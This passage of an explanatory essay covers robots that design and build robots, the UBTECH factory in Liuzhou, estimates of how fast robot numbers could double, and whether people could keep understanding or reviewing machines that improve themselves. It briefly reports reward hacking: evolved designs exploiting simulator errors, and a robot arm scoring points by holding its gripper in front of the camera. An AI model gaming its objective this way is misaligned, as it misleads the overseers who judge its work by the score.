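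Better closure only delays this point. At 99% closure, each robot needs only 1 kilogram from outside, so the same supply supports 4,000 robots a year. That allows just two more doublings, or two more years of growth. Only complete closure, or suppliers that keep growing, would remove the cap.

But the cap could be very high. Factories already make chips and bearings in enormous numbers, so a robot industry that bought a small fraction of them might grow a great deal before running short. Percentage by weight is also a poor measure of difficulty. The chips in a robot may weigh a few grams, but a chip factory is far harder to build than a robot assembly plant.

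### Letting a computer design the body

Von Neumann's machine needs a source of better instructions, such as simulated evolution. In *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms* (2000), Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack, then at Brandeis University, used a program to design crawling robots from bars, motors and artificial neurons. The program kept a population of 200 designs, changed them at random, and favoured those that crawled furthest. After several hundred generations, a 3D printer made the bodies of three of the most successful designs.

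People wrote the simulator, chose crawling distance as the goal, supplied the motors and snapped them into the printed bodies. One robot crawled about as far on a real surface as it had in simulation, but the other two covered well under half their simulated distances. A program that searches for the best simulated crawler will also find designs that exploit mistakes in the simulator, so the sim-to-real gap affects bodies as well as policies.

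Evolution of this kind is slow because most random changes make a design worse. In *Efficient automatic design of robots* (2023), Matthews and colleagues used a simulator that calculates how each small change to the body would affect its speed, so their program could improve a single design step by step. The program began with a random lump that could not walk. After ten designs and about 26 seconds on an ordinary computer, it had produced a body with legs that walked half its length per second. The researchers then cast the body in silicone rubber and connected it to an air supply that inflated its muscles, and the real robot also walked.

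Language models have since taken over some of the designer's work. In *Debate2Create* (2025), Qiu and Cygan had one language model propose changes to the body of a simulated four-legged robot while another wrote the scoring rule for training it to walk. After several rounds, the resulting design travelled 73% further than the standard body. This gain was in simulation, and a real version would need motors and joints as strong as the simulated ones. In *Text2Robot* (2024), Ringel and colleagues built a physical robot. A generative model turned a written request into a three-dimensional shape, and a search program then adjusted the body and its controller together until it could walk. The computing took less than a day, but people still had to assemble the robot, using standard motors and electronics.

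All four projects gave the program an easily measured goal, to move quickly or to move far. A factory robot has to be strong, cheap, safe, easy to repair and possible to assemble, and these requirements conflict. The programs also arranged components that engineers had already developed, and none designed a new motor. This limits how much better the resulting robots can be.

The search programs also stayed the same while their designs improved. A better crawler does not make Lipson and Pollack's program better at inventing crawlers. To do that, the crawler would have to contribute to the search, for example by providing measurements used to correct the simulator.

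### Letting a robot build the body

The NASA team proposed to work towards their lunar factory in four phases, which also make a good scale for judging what robots have built so far:

- **Phase A:** A robot assembles a copy of itself from finished parts, copies its program into the new robot and switches it on. The copy then has to do the same, in what the team called a fertility test.
- **Phase B:** The robot also builds other useful products from finished parts.
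- **Phase C:** It receives only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and has to make the parts. This includes the parts of the machines that make parts.
- **Phase D:** It receives only ores, minerals and soil.

Zykov and colleagues came close to Phase A in *Self-reproducing machines* (2005). Their robot was a stack of four cubes, each about 10 centimetres across. The two halves of each cube could swivel against each other, and electromagnets held neighbouring cubes together. In about two and a half minutes, the stack bent over, picked up loose cubes and piled them into a second stack, which helped to finish itself. But people had made the cubes, each with a motor, magnets and a small computer that already held the program, and they kept placing new cubes within the robot's reach. The robot only had to stack four identical parts, so it was not very far from the one that inserts a fuse.

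Kriegman and colleagues used living material in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021). They formed clusters of about 3,000 frog cells, which swam around a dish and pushed loose cells into piles. A large enough pile developed into a new swimming cluster. Left to themselves, round clusters produced two generations at most. An evolutionary program suggested a C shape, and parents of that shape produced up to four. The researchers shaped those parents and supplied the loose cells for each generation. Using frog cells avoids the problem of manufacturing parts, because each cell already contains its own machinery. But the method depends on frogs to produce the cells, and there is no obvious way to get from such clusters to a machine that could make steel.

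*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) describes robots that grow by absorbing other machines. The group includes Lipson, now at Columbia University. Its robots are motorised bars that can lengthen, shorten and join at the ends with magnets. Single bars crawled together and linked into flat shapes, which then folded into a pyramid. One pyramid added an extra bar as a walking stick and went downhill about two-thirds faster. The robots grew larger and more capable, but only by using bars that people had built. This may be more useful for repair than for reproduction, since a damaged robot could drop a broken bar and pick up a working one.

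*Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development* (Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida, 2015) describes the experiment that comes nearest to joining design and construction. A robot arm glued plastic cubes, some containing motors, into small robots. A camera measured how well each robot moved, and a program based the next generation of ten on the best ones. The researchers ran five experiments of ten generations each, and the fastest robots in the last generation moved about twice as fast as the fastest in the first.

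Every test took place on a real table, so there was no sim-to-real gap. But designing, building and testing each robot took about ten minutes, so a hundred would take nearly 17 hours. Matthews and colleagues' program got through its ten designs in less than half a minute. People made the mother robot, the cubes and the motors, and wrote the program that chose between designs.

The robots the mother robot built were cubes that shuffled across a table and could not build anything. The arm was no better at making robots by the tenth generation than it had been at the start. The manufacturing loop requires the builder itself to improve, as it would if the arm designed a better arm that took over the work. None of these experiments tried this, and none reached Phase C, in which the robot would have to make its own motors and magnets from metal.

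### Robots at work in robot factories

Freitas and Zachary report that in 1980 the Japanese manufacturer Fujitsu Fanuc announced a plant where industrial robots would make other industrial robots "virtually without human intervention". The company forecast that the plant would produce about $70 million worth of robots and other equipment in its first year with only 100 supervisors. Within five years, it hoped to reach $300 million with 200 people, less than a tenth of the usual workforce. A factory could reduce its labour this far without achieving closure, since its robots could machine and assemble parts while other firms supplied the chips and raw materials.

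The workers may now be humanoids, general-purpose robots that can move from one job to another. In 2025 two American companies announced plans to use them this way, though such announcements are weak evidence of what robots do on an assembly line. Figure said that its humanoids would help build more humanoids at BotQ, a plant designed to make up to 12,000 robots a year. Apptronik said that its robot Apollo would eventually help build other Apollos in the factories of its manufacturing partner, Jabil.

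The best-documented recent case is a factory in Liuzhou, in southern China, which the robot maker UBTECH opened on 12 September 2026. According to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes as "Robots Making Robots" Takes Shape* (2026), two of UBTECH's own models, the Cruzr Y1 and Cruzr S2, work there alongside people, stacking and unstacking goods on pallets, loading materials and carrying them around the plant. The assembly area uses robot arms designed to work near people, lifting equipment, driverless vehicles and rotating workbenches.

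*İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, reports that humanoids do not assemble other humanoids from start to finish, and that specialised machines and human workers still do much of the precision assembly. The Cruzr models, which come closest to building their own kind at Liuzhou, run on wheels and deliver parts.

Khaama Press' *China Opens Smart Factory Where Humanoid Robots Build Other Robots* gives a more impressive account, citing company officials who say that robots with cameras and touch sensors pick up small components and install them precisely. Both accounts could be correct if these robots are the fixed arms in the assembly area, since such arms have done this sort of work in other industries for decades. If the officials meant humanoids, they claimed considerably more than the other reports support.

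Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the work at UBTECH's humanoid robot factory the robots do on their own, because the company has not disclosed the share, according to *Роботы делают роботов* (2026) from MixNews, a Russian-language news site in Latvia. The claim that the plant is the first of its kind comes from UBTECH itself, according to Kanchwala's *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (2026).

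UBTECH says that the line can finish a robot every ten minutes and more than 10,000 a year. The two figures are consistent, since 10,000 robots at that rate would take about 1,667 hours, or some 208 eight-hour shifts. But both describe the plant's design capacity. MixNews also points out that each robot takes longer than ten minutes to build, and that the line can finish one that often because many are on it at once. The final tests alone last more than four hours.

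UBTECH may not yet have buyers for that many robots. Gasgoo reports that it sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026. That was about twenty times as many as a year earlier, but the new plant could make more than five times as many robots as the company sells at that rate. According to Khaama Press, some analysts doubt that the world market can absorb 10,000 humanoids a year in the near term.

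The evidence that humanoids can do useful factory work on other products is somewhat better. MixNews describes results that the carmaker BMW published in June 2026 about Figure 02, an earlier Figure model, at its plant in Spartanburg in the United States. Over ten months in 2025, the robot helped produce more than 30,000 cars by picking up metal parts and positioning them for welding. BMW was the robot's customer, not its maker, but it had chosen to run the trial and had its own reasons to present it well. Positioning parts is a real production step, and a robot factory has many like it. But it is a single repetitive task, whereas assembling one of UBTECH's humanoids involves more than 2,000 screws of different specifications, according to Sözcü.

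The Liuzhou plant has not reached the NASA team's Phase A, because its humanoids do not assemble copies of themselves, even from finished parts. A robot there can change its own battery, which UBTECH says takes the Walker S2 about three minutes, but it relies on people for maintenance and repair. Engineers produce the designs, and they tested the plant's layout in a simulation built with the German company Siemens. According to published accounts, UBTECH's humanoids do some of the work but make none of the parts. The batteries, motors, gearboxes, bearings and sensors come from China's large network of electronics and car suppliers.

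## How fast could robots that build robots multiply?

UBTECH's humanoids carry parts around a factory that people designed, built and supply. If machines could do all the work of making robots, from mining ore to final assembly, the number of robots could grow without waiting for more workers. Most estimates put the first doublings at about a year each. The estimates assume that machines can already do almost any physical job, and they differ widely on what would happen after those first doublings.

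### Growth at a steady rate

Suppose each robot adds new robots at a rate of *g* a year. With *N* robots, the number added per year is

d*N*/d*t* = *gN*.

This is exponential growth, *N*(*t*) = *N*₀e^(*gt*), where *N*₀ is the starting number. The number of robots doubles every ln 2/*g* years, or about 0.693/*g*. If *g* is 1, doubling takes about eight months rather than a full year, because new robots start building before the year is over.

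Robots also wear out, so *g* is the rate of production minus the rate of retirement. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) treats humanoids as a population with births and deaths. Let *r* be the number of new robots that each robot contributes per year, and *δ* the share of robots that retire each year. The population can sustain its own growth only if *r*/*δ* is greater than 1. A robot that contributes 0.4 new robots a year leaves, on average, 0.8 successors if it lasts two years and four if it lasts ten. With the two-year lifespan, the population shrinks unless human-run factories add enough robots to make up the difference.

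In this model, output per robot can also change as the population grows. It equals *r*e^(*Ka*), where *a* is the number of robots in billions. A negative *K* might represent competition for materials. The population then levels off at

*a* = ln(*r*/*δ*)/|*K*|,

which is about 2.8 billion robots if *r*/*δ* is 4 and *K* is −0.5. A positive *K* means that robots become more productive as their numbers rise, and this can create a tipping point. If *r*/*δ* is 0.8 and *K* is 0.1, the robots need outside help until there are about 2.2 billion of them, and after that they multiply on their own.

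These values are only illustrations. Zaccone and colleagues point out that there are no production data yet for estimating how output would change with the number of robots.

### Growth that speeds up

A simple way to include the savings that come with production experience is to let the growth rate rise with the number of robots:

d*N*/d*t* = *gN*^(1+*b*).

Here *N* counts robots in multiples of the starting stock, so it begins at 1. Every time the stock doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^*b*. The solution is

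*N*(*t*) = (1 − *bgt*)^(−1/*b*).

When *t* reaches 1/(*bg*), the bracket is zero and *N* becomes infinite. With *g* at 0.693 and *b* at 0.3, this happens after about 4.8 years. The first doubling takes about 11 months, the second 9 and the third 7, because each takes 0.81 times as long as the one before. As in the software model with *r* above 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

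This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, a point at which a formula stops giving a finite answer. The actual number of robots would stay finite. In the example, the stock grows a thousandfold in 4.2 years, and every later doubling has to fit into the remaining seven months. Well before the end, the robots would run short of metal or electricity, or the formula would require them to assemble one another faster than their arms can move. The earlier part of the curve is more informative. At a constant rate of one doubling a year, a thousandfold increase would take ten years, so even modest learning cuts the time by more than half.

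*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) derives a similar explosion in an economic model where data drives automation. If the economy keeps saving at least some fixed share of its output, data and output become infinite in a time of at most 1/(*ωηD*^*η*), where *D* is the stock of data and *ω* and *η* correspond to *g* and *b*. The proof assumes growth of this form, and evidence is needed to tell whether a real economy would grow this way.

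*b* is uncertain. Davidson and Hadshar base their guess on records in which costs halved after 1 to 2.5 doublings of production in hardware, 1 to 10 in chemicals, and about 3 in the economy as a whole. For robots, they guess 1 to 5 doublings, which corresponds to a *b* between 1 and 0.2. If the first doublings take about a year, the formula goes to infinity after 1.4 years when *b* is 1 and after 7.2 years when *b* is 0.2.

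One reader of a repost of the Forethought note expected a superintelligence to learn more than people do from each robot it built, so that costs would fall more steeply. Forethought replied that this would give AI a head start but leave the slope unchanged. If AI learned ten times as much per robot, the robot population might start doubling monthly at 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion. The reader answered that human engineers might reach a plateau where a superintelligence would not, and Forethought agreed that this was possible. In the equation, they disagreed over whether AI would raise *g* once or raise *b* permanently. A permanent rise in *b* would matter far more, because its effect grows with every doubling.

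### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar divide an industrial explosion into three stages.

The first is AI-directed human labour, which is estimated to give a one-off gain of about tenfold by providing workers with expert advice and reorganising their factories. A reader objected that metal and chemical plants already run around the clock, so better-advised workers would not get much more out of them. The point about metal is particularly relevant to robots, which contain a lot of it. The estimate also assumes that the number of manual workers doubles, which the same reader said would be hard because they already far outnumber office workers worldwide.

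The second stage is fully autonomous robot factories. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Using two methods, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI, a doubling would take about a year.

One method compares what factories produce in a year with what they own. In 2022, American manufacturers added about half as much value as their buildings and machines were worth. If all of that value were new buildings and machines, the stock would double in roughly two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect clever management by AI to shorten this time by a factor of two to four, although the difficulty of building factories quickly would lengthen it. But the industries that sell manufacturers electricity and ore would also have to double their own expensive equipment, which this calculation leaves out.

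The other method is to estimate how long a robot would take to earn back its cost. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at the pace of a very productive person might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. Doubling that fast, however, would require building factories in weeks and recovering their cost in months instead of years. These demands become manageable at a doubling time of about two years. Cheap AI labour might halve that, bringing the estimate back to a year.

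*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses similar reasoning and arrives at six months. It treats this as a soft lower limit on growth because robot makers could use outside investment instead of relying on what their robots earn.

Payback times are a weak guide to growth beyond the first robots. The first robot competes with people, but the hundred-millionth would compete mostly with other robots. Its work would fetch a lower price, so it would take longer to pay for itself unless robots also became much cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method than on the other. Their overall result is rough: they give it as about a year in the main text and a few years in an appendix.

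The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Small things are faster to build, and small organisms generally reproduce faster than large ones. In good conditions, rats can double in number in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in under 48 hours, and a bacterium that can double in under ten minutes. Davidson and Hadshar take a doubling time of days or weeks as the limit for robots.

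Forethought first called this an upper bound on the speed, but conceded that the term was wrong after a reader objected that evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible design. The true limit could be higher, because engineers might outdo evolution, or lower, because a fruit fly may be too simple to rebuild an economy.

Another reader urged caution because microbes feed mostly on ready-made organic compounds and need only about 1 megajoule of energy per kilogram, while making industrial equipment from rock takes about 100. Forethought pointed to duckweed, which makes its own food from sunlight and still doubles within days. But duckweed takes in carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals, and does not have to smelt metal. These organisms show that self-reproduction can be very fast, but not that anything able to make steel bearings and computer chips could reproduce at that speed.

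### An estimate from the whole economy

The calculation in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) includes the industries that the factory ratio leaves out. It uses input-output tables, which are government accounts of what every industry buys from every other. The American tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry holds.

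A much simpler economy with only one product, a general-purpose machine, illustrates the method. Suppose a stock of 80 machines makes 100 more a year, and 45 of these replace worn-out machines or serve as raw material. The other 55 can join the stock, which therefore grows at a rate of 55/80, or 0.69 a year, and doubles every year. If people used half of the 55 for other purposes, doubling would take two years.

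With 402 industries, no single ratio gives the answer, because steelmakers need electricity and power companies need steel. Binder uses a method from von Neumann to find the mix of industries that can expand together fastest without any of them running short. He assumes that machines do all the work and that technology stays as it was in 2017. His results depend on what else he assumes:

- If the economy reinvests everything, output doubles roughly every year.
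- With delays for construction, it doubles in well under two years.
- If the economy reinvests only half its output, it doubles every 20 months.
- Without fossil fuels, and at today's production costs, the doubling time is closer to two years than to one.

Making robots and computer chips ten times as expensive would not slow growth significantly, because they would be such a small part of total output.

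Binder's yearly doubling applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but few autonomous robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. In a separate 71-sector model of the transition, he finds that the first doubling of total output would take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

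Binder's estimate is the most complete of these, but dividing production into 402 industries is still coarse. A table that combines all gears into one entry can show enough gears overall even when the particular gear a robot needs is scarce.

### How fast production grows now

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research organisation Epoch AI, start from robots that companies already make. They estimate that production across all types doubles about every three years, but the types differ greatly:

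| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

The number of humanoids appears to be growing faster than even Binder's automated economy, but Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers want today's humanoids for research or marketing. The number of robot arms, which have done useful work for decades, is growing most slowly.

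Production can grow faster in an emergency. During the Second World War, the growth of American fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year. In the cases most comparable to robots, sudden demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Denain and Rivière calculate that a similar shock would shorten the doubling time to between 10 and 16 months for mature types of robot, such as arms and drones.

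People running ordinary factories might double robot production about every year, the same pace that Binder finds for full automation. But the two figures describe different kinds of growth. Wartime aircraft makers took workers, metal and car factories from the rest of the economy, which an industry can do only while it is small enough to draw on others. Binder's figure is for all of industry growing together, when there are no other industries to draw on.

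Zaccone and colleagues are much more cautious. In their fastest scenario, robots initially add about 20% a year to their own numbers, which alone would double them every 3.4 years. They call this a deliberately extreme test, yet the rate is less than a third of what Davidson and Hadshar or Binder expect. The difference is partly because they vary the rate to see how it affects the population, rather than deriving it from what factories can produce.

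### Factories and gears

If demand rose suddenly, manufacturers would first have to build or convert factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant produced trial cars eight months after work began on the site. Denain and Rivière think robot factories could take as little as six to nine months to build in China, though ten to twelve is more usual, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a car plant can be quicker, at six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with perhaps 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

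Growth could still be rapid despite these delays, because companies can build many factories at once. But a factory can't contribute to growth until it opens. If robots took a year to build a factory, and the factory then took a year to produce equipment worth as much as the factory cost, the first doubling would take two years.

The tightest limit on parts comes from precision reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. The humanoid that Denain and Rivière use for their estimate needs six planetary reducers, which carry heavy loads, and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers each year. Either supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times current output, if no other industry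 used any.

A thirtyfold increase is about five doublings. If humanoid production kept doubling every six months and reducer production did not grow, humanoid production would reach the limit set by the reducer supply in two and a half years. Other parts would become scarce soon after. The current supply of torque sensors is enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year, and the supply of servo motors is enough for about 4.5 million. The current version of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, has about 50 actuators in each hand, and widespread use of such hands could worsen the reducer shortage by tripling the number of reducers per robot.

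This ceiling can rise. Reducers need precise machining, but not the ultra-clean factories that chips require, and Chinese suppliers are already expanding. Denain and Rivière think production could grow 10 to 30 times under strong demand. They think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable three years after a sudden rise in demand, and 5 to 10 million is plausible, though even that is small compared with a human workforce of billions.

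Their forecast leaves out robots that build robots and assumes that ordinary people run the expansion. If robots could also make reducers, closure would rise and the supply of reducers could grow with the number of robots. The forecast is therefore most useful for the years before an industrial explosion, when robot supply chains would still depend on people.

### Does every job have to be automated?

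The faster estimates depend on machines doing all the physical work. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines nine arguments against the idea that AI could speed up economic growth about tenfold, including the argument that production bottlenecks would remain.

Binder replies that a few human tasks would delay growth less than people expect. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. If production doubled every year, this would take a little over four years, and he expects someone to automate the last task by then.

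This works only if the freed workers can do the remaining task. Almost anyone could learn to load a truck, but very few of them could help if the last human job is aligning the optics in a chip-making machine. The last tasks to be automated may well be the ones that take years to learn.

Another reply is that most of the economy need not be automated. The Cold Takes blog post *Weak point in most important century full automation* suggests that automating a small set of activities might be enough, such as making computers, solar panels, and mining and manufacturing robots. Binder likewise argues that an automated industrial sector could expand even if AI could not replace doctors or babysitters.

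This removes many jobs from the list, but the rest are difficult, including mining, construction and repair, where no two sites are quite alike. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, and that hardware is not the obstacle, since people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s. Those machines show that a skilled operator can do a lot with crude hands, but the operators were people. Current robot systems have shown much less skill with unfamiliar objects than AI has shown with code. If this gap persists, the estimates of a one-year doubling time will not apply even after AI can do most office work.

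### Energy

Robots and their factories need power, and power stations take energy to build. One reader of the Forethought note cited a review that found solar panels take one to four years to generate the energy used to make them. The reader concluded that a solar-powered factory could not copy itself in less than a year.

The growth equation gives a slightly different limit. If all the energy from the panels went into making more panels, *g* would be 1 divided by the payback time, and the number of panels would double in 0.69 times the payback time, or between about eight months and almost three years. Robots, mines and batteries would also need energy, so the whole system would grow more slowly. A yearly doubling is therefore close to the fastest possible with current solar panels. This fits Binder's finding that an economy without fossil fuels would double nearer to every two years.

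Physics does not fix payback times. Another reader noted that much of the energy used to make a solar panel goes into its glass, so thin-film panels could repay their energy much sooner. Fossil fuels and existing power stations could also supply the energy for the first few doublings.

The same reader offered a physical check on the economic estimates. Industrial equipment takes about 100 megajoules per kilogram to make, and typical machines handle 1 to 10 watts per kilogram. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the time a machine would take to process enough energy to make its own weight in machinery. The reader put this at several months to a year, but the full range is about four months at 10 watts per kilogram to just over three years at 1 watt. This rough calculation, from an online comment, assumes that no machine is ever idle. But it uses no prices or wages, and its range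 includes the doubling times that Binder and Forethought reached from economic data.

Sunlight also limits the total number of robots. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the solar energy reaching the Earth could run 100 trillion humanoids, if each used 100 watts, as a human body does. With solar panels that convert 20% of sunlight into electricity, this would require covering about a quarter of the Earth's surface, an area nearly as large as all its land, and people would presumably object long before the panels covered that much.

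Davidson and Hadshar use this limit to estimate how short doubling times could become. Fewer than 100,000 humanoids existed when they wrote, so 100 trillion would be a billionfold increase. Over that increase, the doubling time would fall from a year to a few days if the growth rate doubled after every five doublings of the stock, to a few hours if it doubled after every three, and to less than a second if it doubled after every one. No factory could produce a robot in less than a second, so in the last case the learning curve couldn't continue all the way to the limit.

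The billionfold increase also depends on counting only humanoids. The initial doubling time of one year applies to all the factories and machines that would make them, of which the world already has many. Davidson and Hadshar think world energy use could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If the whole industrial system can grow only that much, it can double 10 to 13 times instead of 30. If the growth rate doubles with every three doublings of the stock, the doubling time would fall to between two and five weeks. If it takes five doublings, the doubling time would fall to two or three months. That is still very fast, but comparable to how quickly rats multiply, and much slower than bacteria.

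### Minerals and permits

Davidson and Hadshar guess that shortages of raw materials will not hold growth back, because they have never done so for long. People have found new deposits, used less or switched to other materials. A reader of the Forethought repost replied that the economy has grown by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 over the past 10,000 years, which makes a shortage unlikely during the next tenfold increase but is much weaker evidence against one during the next thousandfold increase.

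Binder argues that even a large rise in mining costs would do little to slow growth, because mining accounts for only about 1% of output. If minerals became ten times as expensive to extract, mining would still take up only around a tenth of output. Oil is the exception, because cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold.

Time may matter more than cost. Another reader pointed out that a new mine takes more than a decade to get from exploration to a feasibility study, almost two years for planning and permits, and another 2.6 years to build and start up. Forethought replied that a three-year delay does not mean a three-year doubling time. If robots doubled every year, builders could plan for an economy eight times as large when the mines opened three years later, and start eight times as many mines.

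This is a good answer for deposits that geologists have already explored, but it is less convincing for new ones. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow a thousandfold in a decade, so nearly all the minerals would have to come from deposits known at the start or found through much faster exploration. Robots could drill more test holes at once, and Forethought asked how much of the delay was due to bureaucracy. The estimates of a one-year doubling time exclude such human obstacles.

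Governments could slow or forbid the expansion. Binder accepts that regulation will slow growth, but doubts that it can stop growth everywhere. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to a neighboring state, and a country that allowed them would soon be far richer than one that did not. This is a reason to expect growth somewhere, but not a reason to expect it at the maximum rate. An automated country might still depend on imports of ore or chip-making machines, which other governments could restrict.

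### Who would want so many robots?

To keep expanding, a robot industry needs either buyers or owners who keep reinvesting. UBTECH's new factory can already make far more humanoids than the company sells. Better robots would attract more buyers. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is enough demand for output to double three or four times, not counting demand for new products.

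But output that people consume, such as houses and robots that cook dinner, does not build more robots. Binder expects companies and countries to reinvest most of their output to keep up with their rivals. This is plausible for countries in an arms race, but less so for owners who already have more machines than they can use.

Forethought acknowledged that its estimates assume people reinvest all output. At present they reinvest about 20% and consume the rest. If that continued, the number of robots would double in about five years instead of one.

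## When would the improvements exceed human understanding?

The speed at which robots multiply tells us little about whether people could still follow what the robots were doing. A billion robots would not be hard to understand if they were all copies of one well-documented machine, but a single robot arm might be hard to understand if it rewrote its own training program every night.

In his Scientific American prediction, Kurzweil did not specify what kind of understanding people would lose. They might be unable to explain why a policy or design works, predict what a machine will do, or review its changes as fast as it makes them.

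### Explaining, predicting and keeping up

The mug-grasping arm can have any one of these problems without the others. Suppose its policy changes once a year, and the current one always tilts the wrist before the gripper closes. Nobody can find a reason for this in the network's weights. But after a thousand trials, engineers know that the wrist will tilt and that the arm will lift about 95 ordinary mugs in 100. They can predict what the policy will do, and they can keep up with it because they have a year to study each change, but they can't explain it.

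Another arm follows twenty lines of code that an engineer wrote. She can explain every movement and reviews every edit. If the mugs are wet, she still can't predict whether the next one will slip, because that depends on where the drops of water are.

Suppose 500 robot arms each propose one simple rule a day, such as approaching blue mugs from the left. An engineer can understand any one of these rules in a minute and make a good guess at its effect, but no one has time to check 500 a day.

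### Could people predict a smarter machine?

Vinge (1993) made the best-known argument that people would lose the ability to predict the future. In *Technological Singularity*, a slightly revised version of his symposium essay, he described science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future" and could no longer extrapolate far ahead without reaching something unknowable. The reasoning is presumably that to predict exactly what a cleverer designer will invent, a person would have to invent it first, and would then be just as clever.

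Vinge distinguished "weakly" superhuman minds, which think as people do but faster, from "strongly" superhuman ones, which think in ways that people cannot. He doubted that running a dog's mind at very high speed for a thousand years would produce any human insight. Only a strongly superhuman mind could produce work that people could not understand however long they studied it. People could understand a weakly superhuman mind's work if they had enough time, but at a million times human speed, one day of its thinking would take a person about 2,700 years, so reviewers could not keep up.

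In an email debate about the singularity, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) tried to work out what Vinge was claiming. Vinge summarized his claim as being that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier ones. The economist Robin Hanson complained that this meant little more than expecting big changes once superhuman minds exist.

Hal Finney questioned the popular comparison between people facing machines beyond their understanding and insects facing people. He argued that insects do predict people in the few ways that matter to them. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and cockroaches live very successfully in human houses. People might likewise draw some simple, correct conclusions about machines whose thoughts they could not follow.

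This is a fair point, but a butterfly's instincts work because large animals have been dangerous for a very long time. They don't help it avoid a new insecticide. Rules of thumb learned from past machines could likewise fail when a machine does something new, which is what worried Vinge.

People can often predict an outcome without predicting the steps. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can't guess the grandmaster's moves, but can be nearly certain of losing. Similarly, engineers might confidently expect a well-trained robot arm to get a mug onto a shelf without knowing what path it will take.

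Such predictions depend on knowing what the machine is trying to achieve. The beginner knows that the grandmaster wants to win. Engineers could have predicted that the robot arm would get a high score, but they would have been wrong to predict that it would lift the mug, because it earned points by holding its gripper in front of the camera. The steps can also matter. Engineers could know that the mug will reach the shelf without knowing whether the arm will knock over a glass on the way.

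Another participant, Michael Lorrey, thought that people would never reach the singularity, because their ability to understand would grow as technology advanced. Vinge accepted that someone who became more than human might see it that way, but he expected the change to be as great as the difference between a person and a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish. Better tools could still help ordinary people understand somewhat more, and researchers are building such tools for robot policies.

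### The antenna no one would have drawn

People have used designs that lack an intuitive explanation for some time. In March 2006, NASA launched three small satellites for its Space Technology 5 mission with an antenna that a program had evolved, much as other programs have evolved robot bodies. Linden, Hornby and colleagues describe how engineers chose the general type of antenna and a scoring formula, and the program used a simulator to search for the best lengths and angles of the wires.

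The antennas looked odd. In *Computer scientists at NASA are building software programs that design hardware*, group leader Jason Lohn holds an early four-armed version that resembles a ball of unwound paper clips and says "no human would build an antenna as crazy as this". The one that flew was a single bent wire, which NASA's *Evolved Antenna* page similarly describes as a design that most human designers would never think of.

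But on a model of the spacecraft, two evolved antennas were 93% efficient, while two of the contractor's conventional antennas were 38% efficient. Lohn, Hornby and Linden had reported in 2004 that their antenna met the mission's requirements and the contractor's did not.

The program kept the angle of each bend because the whole antenna scored well, not because anyone had a reason for choosing that angle. Engineers could therefore only partly explain the design, but they could predict how it would perform, because the simulator could calculate its signal in every direction. They also understood some of its properties very well. When NASA changed the satellites' orbit, they knew that the four-armed design would no longer work, because its symmetry left it with no signal straight overhead. They evolved the single-wire version in less than a month.

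### What researchers can read inside a robot policy

A robot policy is hard to explain because no simple theory connects its millions or billions of weights to the robot's movements. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* that methods for interpreting such policies "fall far short" of those for classical robots, whose engineers work from explicit equations of motion. They were still able to steer a policy, in simulation and on a real arm, by changing its internal activity while it ran.

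Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) ran a much larger study, *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, with five vision-language-action models and more than 420,000 task attempts, nearly all simulated. They trained probes, small programs designed to read one fact from a network's internal activity. The probes identified with over 99% accuracy which kind of instruction a model had received.

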